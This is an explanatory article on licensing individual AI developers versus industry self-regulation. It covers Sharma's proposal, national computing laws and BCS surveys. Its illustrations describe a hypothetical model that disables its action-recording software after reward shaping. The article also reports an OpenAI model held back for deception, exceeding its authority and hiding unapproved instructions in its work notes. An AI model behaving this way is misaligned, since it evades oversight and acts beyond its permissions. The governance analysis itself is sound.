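# Licensing individual AI researchers and developers, compared with industry self-regulation

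## How does licensing a person differ from relying on an industry body?

Under proposals to license individual AI researchers and developers, a government would forbid people to build certain AI systems unless they held a license in their own name, which they could lose for misconduct. Doctors, lawyers and nuclear reactor operators already work under such licenses. The usual alternative is industry self-regulation, in which companies agree on safety rules among themselves or pay a private body to write and enforce them. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

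A decision about whether to release a model can illustrate the difference. Suppose a frontier developer plans to release a model on a Thursday, and its sales department has already promised the model to customers. That Monday, testers find that when they tell the model to repair a fault on a practice network, it sometimes switches off the software that records its actions. This happens in four of 200 runs, and nobody on the team can explain it.

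Under a personal licensing system, a likely rule is that no model can be released until a licensed engineer approves it. She is then the "responsible person", who answers personally for the decision. If she approves a model that goes on to damage a hospital's records, a licensing board can investigate her and take away her license, which bars her from doing the work for any employer. That risk gives her a solid reason to refuse if her manager presses her to approve a release. But the board has no power over the company, or over an unlicensed executive who chose the release date. The signature requirement is also separate from the license, which settles who may do the work, so a government could require a named person to sign without licensing anyone.

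An industry body holds the company responsible. Its rules might require a company to report a finding about a model and wait for outside testers to examine the model before releasing it. If the company releases it anyway, the body can publicize the breach, fine the company or expel it. Expulsion is a weaker penalty if the company doesn't need to be a member, and where membership is voluntary, the company can resign before releasing the model. An engineer who works on the model answers only to her employer, and if it dismisses her, she can soon start at a competitor.

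### Forms of license

Policy writers use the word "license" for several arrangements with quite different effects, including some that are only certification. A certification is a voluntary credential that attests to a person's competence. For example, the private association ISC2 awards the CISSP to information-security specialists who pass an exam and have enough experience. Employers value it, but a person without it may lawfully do the same job.

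Registration is entry on an official list, with or without a test of competence. Home-improvement contractors in Pennsylvania must register with the state's attorney general and show that they carry insurance, but they don't have to take an exam. A personal license goes further by combining a test at the start with the possibility of losing the right to work later. In medicine, the standard example, someone who treats patients without a license commits an offence, however skilled they are.

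Two other kinds of permission apply to a company or an AI system rather than a person. A company license is legal permission that an organization must hold to operate, whoever it employs. The utility that runs an American nuclear power plant holds an operating license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, and keeps it when the plant manager leaves. Model approval would be permission to train or release one particular AI system. The closest familiar example is the approval of a new drug by the US Food and Drug Administration. Even a reputable manufacturer with well-qualified chemists may not sell a new drug until the agency has approved it. In the Thursday case, a company license would put the developer's whole business at risk if it behaved recklessly. Under model approval, the developer would have to wait for an official to make the decision.

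Whether a credential is a license depends on what the law does to people who work without it, not on its name. American stockbrokers "register" with their industry's regulator, but their registration works as a personal license because they may not sell securities to the public without it.

### Forms of self-regulation

In the loosest form of self-regulation, companies make voluntary promises that no outside body can enforce. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, describes the commitment as voluntary and nonbinding, which is undisputed, and argues that such self-regulation amounts to no regulation. That argument comes from a campaigner for public licensing, and companies may have their own reasons to keep a public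 promise.

A self-regulatory organization, or SRO, is a private body that an industry runs or funds to write and enforce rules for its members. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which American video-game publishers set up in 1994, rates games by age and can fine a publisher that conceals content from its raters. The board, rather than the publisher, decides whether the publisher broke a rule, although the industry funds the board.

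A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) adds compulsory membership and a government supervisor that can review or change the body's rules and penalties. The standard example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, must approve most of its rules, and can set aside its penalties. A frontier developer under such a body could not escape the rules by resigning, because it would lose its right to do business. If the members wrote a weak rule about worrying test results, the supervisor could order a stricter one.

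### Two separate choices

With these terms in hand, any scheme can be placed by two questions: who holds the permission, and who issues it?

| Who holds it | A state agency issues it | A supervised industry body issues it | A private body issues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A doctor's license from a state medical board | A broker's registration with FINRA | A security specialist's CISSP certificate |
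| A company | A nuclear plant's operating license | A brokerage firm's membership of FINRA | A firm's ISO 27001 certificate for information security |
| A product | The approval of a new drug | The listing of a share on the New York Stock Exchange | The UL safety mark on a toaster |

Personal licensing and self-regulation can be combined, as many professions have long done. In this table, personal licensing is a row and self-regulation is a column. The broker in the middle of the top row holds a personal license issued by an industry body. The licensing of doctors is less purely governmental than its place in the table suggests, since doctors fill most of the seats on a typical state medical board. The legal scholar Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, proposes a licensing body of AI engineers for AI engineers and describes the arrangement as "Self-governance with the force of law."

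The table's rows show who faces the penalty, and its columns show who writes the rules and judges breaches. A penalty on a person follows that person from one employer to the next but doesn't affect the employer's budget or deadlines. A penalty on a company affects its budget but may never reach the individual who made the choice. An industry body usually knows the technology better than an agency does, but it is also more exposed to capture, which is control of a regulator, board or SRO by the people under its authority. A state board full of AI engineers could also be captured and come to protect AI engineers.

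A government can regulate both individuals and the firms that employ them. Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, pointed out in the Law Gazette in late 2023 that Britain does this for some individuals in finance, and that either the person or the employer can be fined or banned. They want the same for AI, along with rules for the technology itself. Their rules for individuals would cover anyone "who develops AI systems in the course of business", whatever their job title or degree.

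### Does any country require a personal license to develop AI?

On paper, at least two countries, Nigeria and Zambia, require a personal license for computing work in general, and both laws are worded broadly enough to cover much AI development.

Nigeria's *Computer Professionals (Registration Council of Nigeria) Act* of 1993 makes it an offence for an unregistered person to practise computing as a member of the profession for reward. It defines the profession as that of "using computerised machinery and other techniques related thereto", which covers training a neural network and arguably covers an accountant using a spreadsheet. A person counts as practising if they give paid professional help on matters relating to the use of computers. On a plain reading, a salaried AI researcher in Lagos has to register, but a hobbyist who trains a model at home without pay does not. Applicants need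 either a pass in a recognized exam followed by practical training, or an accepted qualification and enough experience. They must also be of good character and have no conviction for fraud or dishonesty. A disciplinary committee can reprimand members or strike them off, and they have 28 days to appeal to the Federal High Court. The Act contains all the parts of a personal license, but it does not mention AI, and its entry requirements include no test of AI safety.

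The council that runs the register still says that practising without registration and a current license is illegal. Its president, Essien Eyo, told reporters so in May 2026 (Erunke, 2026, *CPN moves to sanitise Nigeria IT sector, bans unlicensed practice*; Tyessi, 2026, *CPN to Mark 20th IT Professionals’ Assembly with Focus on Digital Resilience*). His statement is good evidence of how the council reads its own statute, but rather weak evidence that developers comply. Eyo also called for an end to "quackery", which suggests that unlicensed practice is common, and Erunke mentions no prosecution. The maximum fine is 1,000 naira on summary conviction and 5,000 naira on indictment, a few US dollars at recent exchange rates, although a court can also impose up to two years in prison after indictment. The National Assembly's *A Bill for an Act to Amend the Computer Professionals* (2025) sought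 to raise some of these penalties.

Zambia's legal definition is closer to what an AI researcher does. *The Information and Communications Technology Association of Zambia Act* (2018) defines an information and communications technology (ICT) professional as someone with the skill to "conduct research, plan, design, write, test" and improve systems and software. Such a person may not practise without a practising certificate, which expires every 31 December. The Act also forbids anyone to employ a person who lacks one. Either offence carries a fine, up to seven years in prison, or both. It is unclear how far the ban extends, because the same section defines "practice" narrowly, as paid services for firms that serve the public or for networked infrastructure, but attaches that definition to only one subsection. If a court applied it throughout, a researcher in a private laboratory with no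 public product might fall outside the law.

An industry body can itself issue personal licenses. In Zambia, a professional association, formerly the Computer Society of Zambia, issues the certificate, and the Act directs it to keep standards "consistent with the principle of self regulation and the public interest". The minister makes some of the regulations. The Zambian developer's position is therefore close to that of the American broker in the table, who also holds a personal license from an industry body under some state control. Nigeria's council falls somewhere between the table's first two columns. The minister appoints five of its 25 members and can give it general directives, though not in individual cases, while the national computing association elects twelve.

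In 2024 the Zambian government tried to apply its law by telling all ICT professionals to register by the end of September. An official said that more than 400 central government staff had done so, according to Zambia Monitor's *Govt sets September deadline for ICT professionals to register with ICTAZ* (2024). A government can register its own employees fairly easily, so that figure doesn't show how many private developers registered. The technology minister also signed a further legal instrument on professional conduct that year, according to Zambia Monitor's *Mutati unveils ICT statutory instrument to boost ethics, professionalism* (2024).

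Ghana may go the same way, but its present law is in dispute. A draft bill would forbid public and private institutions to appoint ICT professionals whom the National Information Technology Agency has not certified, according to MyJoyOnline's *The Draft NITA Bill should be shredded*, a commentary opposing the bill. The commentary adds that the bill's definitions seem to confine certified professionals to the public sector. Gbeasor's *Ghana’s Digital Future Is Being Built Right Now*, which supports the bill, says it is aimed at suppliers to the state and to critical infrastructure. MyJoyOnline's *NITA defends ICT fees, rejects claims of ‘digital coup’* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the agency said the bill was still out for consultation and that existing regulations already provided for the registration of ICT professionals. MyJoyOnline's *Regulation by invoicing* counters that a 2008 statute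 does not allow the agency to license individuals, and argues that a schedule of fees cannot give it that power. If that reading is right, Ghana would need the new bill, or something like it, before it could license developers.

Turner and Goodman stated in late 2023 that no country had yet proposed to make AI a regulated profession. That claim is now three years old, and even then it held only for schemes that single out AI, since Nigeria's Act was already thirty years old. The best-known AI laws passed since then regulate organizations and systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026, *Zooming In On AI*). It does not license these companies, which need no permission to operate. The European Union's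 AI Act puts its duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems. China requires providers of certain public generative services to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, which is closer to model approval. An engineer needs no personal license to train a frontier model in San Francisco, London or Beijing, though some smaller jurisdiction may have a personal license for AI that has attracted no notice.

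## What would a license for an individual AI developer involve?

The most detailed plan for a personal license in AI comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. Her article *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) expands her short 2023 essay into a proposal for a set of institutions, modeled mainly on American medicine. Nobody could build a commercial AI product without a license, and an engineer who fell below the profession's standards could lose hers. Sharma would license engineers rather than companies, partly because an engineer can take her license with her to a start-up. She leaves many of the details to a board that doesn't exist yet. The plan is still far from becoming a bill, though the policy adviser David Evan Harris mentioned it at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic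 Oath for AI*.

### The board

Congress would first pass a law that makes the license compulsory and creates a board to issue it. Professional licenses usually come from the states, but Sharma prefers one federal board because AI products cross state lines easily. The federal government already licenses pilots and nuclear reactor operators.

In her 2023 essay, Sharma described a board of AI engineers. In her 2025 article, she added lay members to represent the public and suggested seating as many non-practicing engineers as practicing ones. She cites medical boards, where majorities of practicing doctors have been able to write rules that keep other people out of the work. Non-practicing engineers may not represent the public, however, since a retired engineer might still own shares in her old employer. Sharma doesn't specify how many seats lay members should have.

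She also suggests that Congress could let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards, in case engineers prove unwilling to punish their colleagues. Engineers would then write the rules but not enforce them, so the profession would be only partly self-governing. Accounting in the United States already works partly this way, with the SEC as enforcer.

Staffing may be the weakest part of the plan. Sharma reports that state medical boards are understaffed and poorly funded, and asks the government to give the AI board ample resources. But one of her main arguments against ordinary regulation is that the government can't hire AI experts, whose pay packages she puts in the high six figures. A federal licensing board would need to recruit from the same group to find investigators who can read training logs. Engineers from industry could sit part-time on hearing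 panels to help judge cases, but that wouldn't help the board investigate them.

### The work that needs a license

The board, rather than Congress, would decide what counts as "AI engineering". Sharma thinks training a model must count and configuring one probably does. She leaves open whether people who compile training data or test finished models would need a license. She thinks a statutory definition would become outdated because the boundaries of professions change. Nurse practitioners, for example, now do work once reserved for physicians. An AI board might later create several tiers of license or allow unlicensed engineers to do some tasks.

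These details are important enough to settle early. If the board left testing out of its definition, the testers in the Thursday case would have no professional duty to report the fault they found and no professional standard to cite if their manager told them to keep quiet.

A draft government bill in Ghana is an example of such delegation. NITA's *National Information Technology Authority Act, 2025* (2025) provides for "the licensing and certification of ICT service providers and professionals" and lists offences relating to both. According to MyJoyOnline's critical commentary, *Ghana's Digital Crossroads* (2026), Section 46 leaves the criteria and procedure for certifying professionals to the authority, and the bill makes no specific provision for AI practitioners. A machine-learning engineer would therefore apply as a general ICT professional and could learn the terms only after the bill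 became law.

### Entry and standards

In 2023 Sharma asked whether applicants would need a particular degree, an exam or a few years of work, and whether the license would expire and holders would have to keep studying. By 2025 she wanted every AI degree to require a course in safety, security or ethics, which very few do. She also expects a licensing system to accredit degree programs and test applicants' skill. These rules would shut out self-taught engineers, who are common in software, unless the board offered another route, such as a longer period of supervised work.

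Licensed engineers would have to follow technical and ethical standards. In Sharma's examples, a technical standard might require engineers to check training data for privacy violations and bias, record design decisions, and carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. An ethical standard might require them to refuse some jobs. Her example is hiring software that claims to judge an applicant's personality, which she says doesn't work.

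Her model for writing standards is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the reference book of American psychiatry. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing the literature, drafting criteria, testing them in the field and taking public comments. She finds existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison, including those from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. She also warns Congress not to write the standards into statute, because state legislatures did so with medical guidelines, which then became outdated.

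Six years is a long time in AI. A committee that started on that schedule in October 2020 would be publishing its manual this month, and ChatGPT would have appeared about two years into its work. Sharma accepts that the process could take years, and argues that a profession can begin with crude rules against the worst practices. That seems right, and a short list of forbidden practices could be ready fairly soon, but an engineer probably couldn't use it to decide whether an unexplained fault in four of 200 runs should stop a release.

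Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard, because the field is young and its members agree on so little. Sharma cites his doubts but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that licensing would force the field to mature. Her main precedent is medicine, where licensing, longer courses and better science arrived together over decades, so it's hard to tell how much licensing contributed.

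### Complaints, penalties and lawsuits

A colleague or a member of the public could complain to the board about a licensed engineer. The board would investigate, send the more serious cases to a formal hearing, and allow an appeal. Sharma takes her list of penalties from medicine. The milder ones are censure, fines, community service and compulsory training. The board could also put an engineer on probation, restrict her to certain kinds of work, or suspend or revoke her license.

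The board would need to know whom to charge when dozens of people had worked on a model. Sharma proposes a rule from civil engineering. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for every part of it, including parts other people had managed. Similarly, whoever gave final approval to an AI product would be responsible for all the work behind it, from the choice of data to the red-teaming.

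An injured person could also sue the engineer for malpractice. In an ordinary negligence claim, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may ignore what others in the trade usually do. In a malpractice claim, the jury must judge the defendant by what competent members of the profession customarily do, as other professionals describe it in testimony. American courts have generally refused to treat computing as a profession in this sense, partly because it has no compulsory license. This is one reason Sharma wants the license to come first.

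Under the malpractice standard, a stranger harmed by a model could sue its engineer even if they had never dealt with each other, and a disclaimer in a contract wouldn't protect the engineer. The records that the standards required the engineer to keep would help the stranger prove what went wrong. But an engineer who had followed accepted practice, or a minority view with respectable support, would usually win, however bad the result. Sharma counts this protection as an advantage because it leaves room for experiment.

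Judging developers by the custom of their profession is less of an advantage when only a handful of companies build frontier models. If all of them test a new model for two weeks, two weeks is the custom, and most of the experts who could testify about it will have worked for one of those companies. The licensing board could set a stricter rule, but only if the engineers on it were willing to condemn their own employers' practices.

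Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. The insurer would then pay most of the damages, so the main risk to an engineer would be losing her license. The licensing board could also hear complaints that a court would dismiss. American courts require plaintiffs to show that they personally suffered a concrete injury, which may be hard for someone who suspects that a model treats people like her slightly worse.

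### The exemption for research

Sharma distinguishes the practice of AI engineering from its science. Licenses traditionally apply to people who offer the public an expert service, so engineers in research laboratories would not need one. Neither would contributors to open-source communities, who publish software for anyone to use and change. She compares both groups to doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory, which does not count as practicing medicine. She adds that other regulation of their work may be justified.

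The leading proposal for a personal license in AI would leave out a large share of AI researchers. This is sensible for most of them. A graduate student who trains a small model to sort photographs of beetles doesn't endanger anyone, so a licensing exam would mostly waste her time.

The comparison with medicine fails for more powerful systems. A drug in a laboratory freezer harms nobody until someone takes it, whereas a model that can use software tools may act while its developer is still training or testing it. In October 2026, Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reported that OpenAI had held back a new model after tests found that it was deceptive and exceeded its authority. Before its planned release, the model had tried to use outside tools in situations where that could be unsafe, and during training it had sometimes slipped unapproved instructions into notes that summarized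 its work. OpenAI described that behavior as extremely rare, and the article mentions no damage.

OpenAI's engineers would probably need a license under Sharma's plan, since the company trains models to sell them. But on a literal reading, "commercial AI products" would not include an experimental model that the company trains purely to study, a model that only its own staff will use, or a powerful model that a university trains but never sells. The people building these models would not need a license, although the risk before release would be much the same. Companies would also have a reason to call their work research for as long as possible.

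The open-source exemption has a different weakness. Sharma says these communities are not building systems for public consumption, but anyone can download a published model. She also imagines the profession banning the open release of highly capable models, so that Meta could not make its engineers publish one. Volunteers could still publish a similar model under the exemption.

A government could close most of these gaps by tying the license to what a model can do, regardless of who trains it or why. It would then have to measure capability before the model was finished, which is difficult. The usual shortcut is to measure the computing power used in training. Sharma criticizes this approach because weaker models can also do harm, and because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

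### Other ways to decide who is covered

Turner and Goodman's definition in the Law Gazette covers an individual "who develops AI systems in the course of business", by which they mean for pay. It includes many of the researchers whom Sharma exempts. A salaried researcher at a non-profit AI company would count, and so would the team with the experimental model. They took the idea from British finance, which regulates people by function because job titles vary and roles keep changing.

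The drawback is that their definition also covers many people whose work carries little risk, such as an analyst who uses machine learning to forecast a supermarket's sales. How much this would matter depends on what the license required of the analyst. Turner and Goodman mention training, certification and continuing requirements, but their short article does not specify an exam, a board or a scale of penalties.

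Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suggested another approach in a 2023 BBC interview reported by The Herald. He wanted all companies building powerful AI products to be on a register so that governments could track and audit them. He also said that "people who are close to these systems" should have "a kind of certification", with training in ethics that computer scientists don't usually get. He didn't say whether people without the certificate could still do the work. Being "close to these systems" may be a better test of who should be covered than payment or sale, because it depends on the power of the model a person handles.

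The table applies the three tests to four imaginary people.

| Person | Builds commercial AI products | Develops AI for pay | Works close to powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer who trains a frontier model for sale | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A salaried researcher who studies a frontier model that nobody will sell | Probably exempt | Covered | Covered |
| An analyst who forecasts a supermarket's sales | Probably exempt | Covered | Exempt |
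| A volunteer who helps to publish a powerful open-source model | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

Some engineers would rather extend their existing license to AI. The American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says that people who "design, develop, deploy, or oversee" AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. This includes people who install or supervise a system that somebody else built. A control-room manager at a power station might be covered, but it's arguable whether the researcher who trained the underlying model had a "direct" impact on anyone. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work and standing if the law required their credentials in AI.

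### The British register

BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is Britain's professional body for computing. It has around 70,000 members and already keeps a public register of IT professionals. In 2024, its paper *Living with AI and emerging technologies* recommended that every technologist in a high-stakes IT role, particularly in AI, should be a registered professional. Non-technical chief executives would share the accountability, and staff would have protected ways to report unethical orders. The background was the Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office used computer-generated evidence to prosecute the people who ran its branches, some of whom went to prison, while senior officials knew of severe faults in the accounting system. UKAuthority reported that Rashik Parmar, then chief executive of BCS, compared the proposal to the register of doctors, who can be "struck off".

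The paper drew on an online survey that 1,304 BCS members answered in August 2023. In the past year, 19% had faced an ethical challenge at work, 69% had not, and 12% weren't sure. (The paper elsewhere puts the share who had faced one at about a third, which is true only if the unsure are included.) Asked how their organization had helped, 41% of those who answered said they had no support. Of that group, 13% said they had been threatened with dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their jobs. If only people who had faced a challenge answered the question, that 13% is about 13 people. This is weak evidence that engineers need protection when they object.

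A year later, BCS made a narrower and more concrete proposal. *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) recommends making registration a condition of all public-sector technology jobs and of winning government technology contracts, starting with senior staff. It also recommends that public bodies use a register for high-impact roles, including work on automated decisions about access to essential services, sensitive data such as medical records, and critical infrastructure.

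BCS's 2024 paper calls such people "licenced professionals", and both proposals use the language of medicine, but neither would make it an offence to develop AI while unregistered. The 2025 proposal would work through hiring and procurement. A company that sold nothing to the state could still employ unregistered developers, so a researcher at a private frontier developer in London might never encounter the register.

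BCS has an interest in the outcome because it suggests that the government use BCS's own register, and it awards the credentials that would get people onto it. One of these, Chartered IT Professional status, now recognizes AI expertise, according to BCS's *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community*. That interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and a body with an existing register could start faster than a new one. BCS's *CIO network ethics, professionalism and trust* warns that accountability must not become a way of scapegoating professionals for honest mistakes. That danger applies to both BCS's own proposal and Sharma's rule about the final signature.

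### Public support for registration

BCS supported its 2025 proposal with a YouGov poll of 2,202 UK adults, conducted online on 6 and 7 August 2025 and weighted to represent the adult population. BCS reported that 85% agreed that IT professionals who work on systems affecting the public should be "required to join a public register" and to follow an independent code of conduct, as doctors and lawyers do. On AI, 82% agreed that people in roles with a high impact on others' lives "should be required to hold Chartered, or professionally registered status". Three-quarters said they would trust a registered IT professional more, though only 21% would trust them "a lot more".

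BCS calls this support "irrefutable", which is too strong. The comparison with doctors and lawyers encourages agreement, and none of the statements that BCS reports mentions a drawback, such as higher prices or fewer engineers. The report doesn't include the questionnaire, and BCS gives two different versions of the AI result. On its website, BCS says 82% believed that such people "should be professionally registered and held to independent standards". A respondent could agree with that and still oppose a legal requirement. The questions were also about IT professionals in general, so the answers reveal little about public opinion on licensing researchers at frontier developers.

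The poll suggests that the public has no strong preference about who should be responsible for high standards in IT. Respondents could apparently choose several answers. Half picked an independent professional body such as BCS, 46% the government, 42% employers, 41% a dedicated digital or AI regulator, 34% industry-wide certification boards and 33% technology companies.

Support among IT professionals seems weaker, at least for AI. BCS's *Accountability and becoming chartered* reports on an online survey of 1,061 BCS members in November 2024. When asked in which roles people should show accountability through chartered status, 74% chose cybersecurity and 63% chose AI. These members chose to join a professional body and to answer its survey, so engineers outside BCS may well be less keen.

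### An illustration: one engineer from application to hearing

The following hypothetical case assumes that Congress has passed a law like the one Sharma proposes, and that the board has settled the questions she leaves open in plausible ways.

Helen Marsh studies statistics and spends three years at a non-profit laboratory, training language models that nobody outside the laboratory uses. She needs no license for this work. A company that sells software to hospitals then offers her a job on a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Because this model is a commercial product, she must apply to the licensing board for a license. Her degree included no courses in safety or ethics, so she must take one of each before the exam. She passes on her second attempt. She works under a licensed colleague for her first year, and after that she must renew her license every two years.

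Four years later, Marsh is the engineer who approves releases. Under the board's guideline on medical systems, developers should test a model on records from every kind of hospital that will use it. Her team has records from five city hospitals but none from rural ones. The sales director wants the model installed before the flu season. Marsh objects by email. He replies that the rural records will arrive in January, and she signs off on the release.

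In December, a nurse at a rural hospital notices that the model keeps placing elderly patients with infections near the bottom of the queue. One of them dies after waiting five hours. The nurse complains to the board, and an investigator asks the company for the record of decisions that the guideline requires Marsh to keep. The record includes the emails, and the board sends the case to a hearing.

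Marsh's lawyer argues there that another team chose the data and that the sales director set the date. An engineer from a rival company testifies that a competent developer would have kept the model out of rural hospitals until the missing records came in. The panel consists of two practicing engineers, a retired one and a lay member. They accept that Marsh was under pressure, but decide that her signature covered the data as well as the code. They suspend her license for six months and bar her from medical systems for two years, and she does not appeal. The patient's family sues her for malpractice, and the insurer settles. Her employer pays the premiums, and by March it has replaced her with another licensed engineer.

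During the investigation, a former colleague makes a separate complaint about Marsh's time at the non-profit laboratory. Marsh once left a model running over a weekend with access to the open internet, against the laboratory's rules, and it sent several thousand fraudulent emails before anyone noticed. The board closes that complaint without a hearing because the laboratory wasn't selling the model, so under the research exemption Marsh had not been practicing AI engineering.

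## Can individuals be held responsible when large teams and AI systems do the work?

Helen Marsh's lawyer argued that other people had chosen the data and the release date, but the panel suspended her anyway. Her signature made the case easier to decide, though it didn't necessarily make the decision fairer. When many people contribute to a harm, it's hard to say who deserves the blame, and perhaps none of them was clearly negligent. The political scientist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this "the problem of many hands".

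In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of "many hands" to computing and described it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were developers' habit of dismissing bugs, people's habit of blaming the computer, and companies' practice of owning software without accepting liability for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers had left errors in its software, the manufacturer had left out hardware safeguards that earlier machines had, and operators had grown used to frequent error messages. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extended the idea of many hands to machine learning.

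Philosophers disagree about exactly when a person deserves blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A licensing board would at least need to ask what each person knew and what they could have changed.

### One training run, five people

Suppose the developer in the Thursday case released its model on schedule. Six weeks later, a hospital tells the model to speed up a database. The model switches off the program that records its actions, then deletes nine days of test results that it mistakes for duplicates. Without that record, technicians take eleven days to work out what is missing. An inquiry traces the failure to choices by five people.

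A data engineer had collected 40,000 recordings of technicians repairing practice networks, and cut each one off after 30 minutes to save money. In about 300 of them, the technician paused the recording program to speed up the repair and restarted it at the end, after the 30-minute cutoff. The model therefore learned from examples in which nobody turned the program back on. The engineer had checked 200 recordings, as the company required, but a sample that size would contain one or two of the 300 on average.

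A researcher designed the reward, the score that determines what behavior training reinforces. She gave points for fixing the fault and a bonus for speed. Repairs ran slightly faster with the recording program off, so training strengthened the habit of turning it off. An evaluator then found this behavior in four of 200 test runs. She rated it "minor" on the company's scale because nothing had broken on the practice network, and noted that nobody could explain it.

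A security engineer could have stopped the model from switching off the program, but he fixed serious faults first and left this one for the next version. An executive then read a two-page summary that listed no serious faults and approved the release.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed | Grounds for discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | He had shortened the recordings, but didn't know what he had lost | The length of the recordings | Probably none, since he made the required check |
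| Reward designer | Models often exploit gaps in a reward | The speed bonus | Perhaps failing to check the fastest repairs for shortcuts, if competent researchers usually do |
| Evaluator | The model sometimes switched off the program, for no known reason | Her rating, but not the release date | Little, since she reported the fault and followed the scale |
| Security engineer | Hospitals would give the model wide access, and a "minor" fault remained | The model's access | Perhaps the delay, if he had read the evaluator's note |
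| Executive | The summary and the promised date | The release date | Relying on the summary, if a rule required her to read the full results |

The evaluator knew the most about the fault but couldn't stop the release, while the executive could stop it but knew very little. Most of the possible grounds for discipline depend on a duty set beforehand. If a rule had forbidden the release of any model with an unexplained fault in its monitoring, the executive's approval would clearly have breached it. Licensing can therefore address the problem of many hands better by assigning duties in advance than by looking for a culprit afterwards.

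A board could suspend the evaluator for choosing the word "minor", but her replacement would use the same company scale, which rated faults by the damage they had already done. Only the company, or a body with power over it, could change that scale. NEBHE, a New England higher-education body, points out that looking for a culprit is tempting because one reckless person makes a simpler story than a series of small decisions.

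### Who should need the license?

A government could license everyone who works on the model. All five people could then cite professional standards when they objected to something, and the board could investigate any of them. The hospital might still lose its test results, because five licensed people could make the same defensible choices. The rule would also be expensive because it would cover many people doing routine work, and it could still miss some people whose work mattered. Choi (2024) observes in *AI Malpractice* that AI modelers often reuse existing datasets or pay others to compile them. The shortened recordings might have come from a supplier abroad who never saw the model.

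Licensing only certain functions would cost less, and each exam could test a specific skill, but choosing the functions is difficult. Choi finds that people exercise most of their discretion early on, when they choose a learning algorithm, the settings that govern training and some of the data. He describes compiling new datasets as "largely rote and perfunctory", so a government following his account might license the reward designer and not the data engineer. But the failure came from the combination of the shortened recordings and the speed bonus, and a license for one function wouldn't make anyone responsible for checking how it interacted with another. A company could also move an awkward decision to a job that didn't need a license.

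The third possibility is to require a licensed responsible person to approve defined steps, such as the start of training, the first use of the model outside a test network, and its release. Britain already makes named senior managers in finance answer for defined parts of their firms. In the hospital case, such a rule could have given one person both the full test results and the power to stop the release. She would still have depended on other people's reports, and the word "minor" might have misled her too. An employer could also choose someone unlikely to object, or give the responsible person more approvals than she could handle. An evaluator who hid results could move to another company with no record of the misconduct.

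The responsible-person rule handles this example best, provided the approver can see the evidence and refuse approval without losing her job. Her colleagues would also need a duty to report faults to her, which the government could impose without making each of them pass an exam.

### How much of the development work does AI do?

In the example, people made all the choices that led to the failure. AI now does much of this work at Anthropic, a frontier developer that uses its own model, Claude, to help build later versions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure counts lines of code that reach production.

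Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to a newer figure from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, reported by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Rai doesn't say whether "contributions" means the same as merged lines, so some of the apparent increase since May could come from a change in definition. Such claims have been disputed before. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* expressed doubt that this had happened even at Anthropic.

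Code is only part of AI research, and in September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of the wider work. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, where "collaborates" means doing large parts of it under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works without any human involvement.

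Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Anthropic was using its own product to assess itself. The index also differs from the share of code Claude writes, since Claude can write nearly all the code for a task while a person directs every step.

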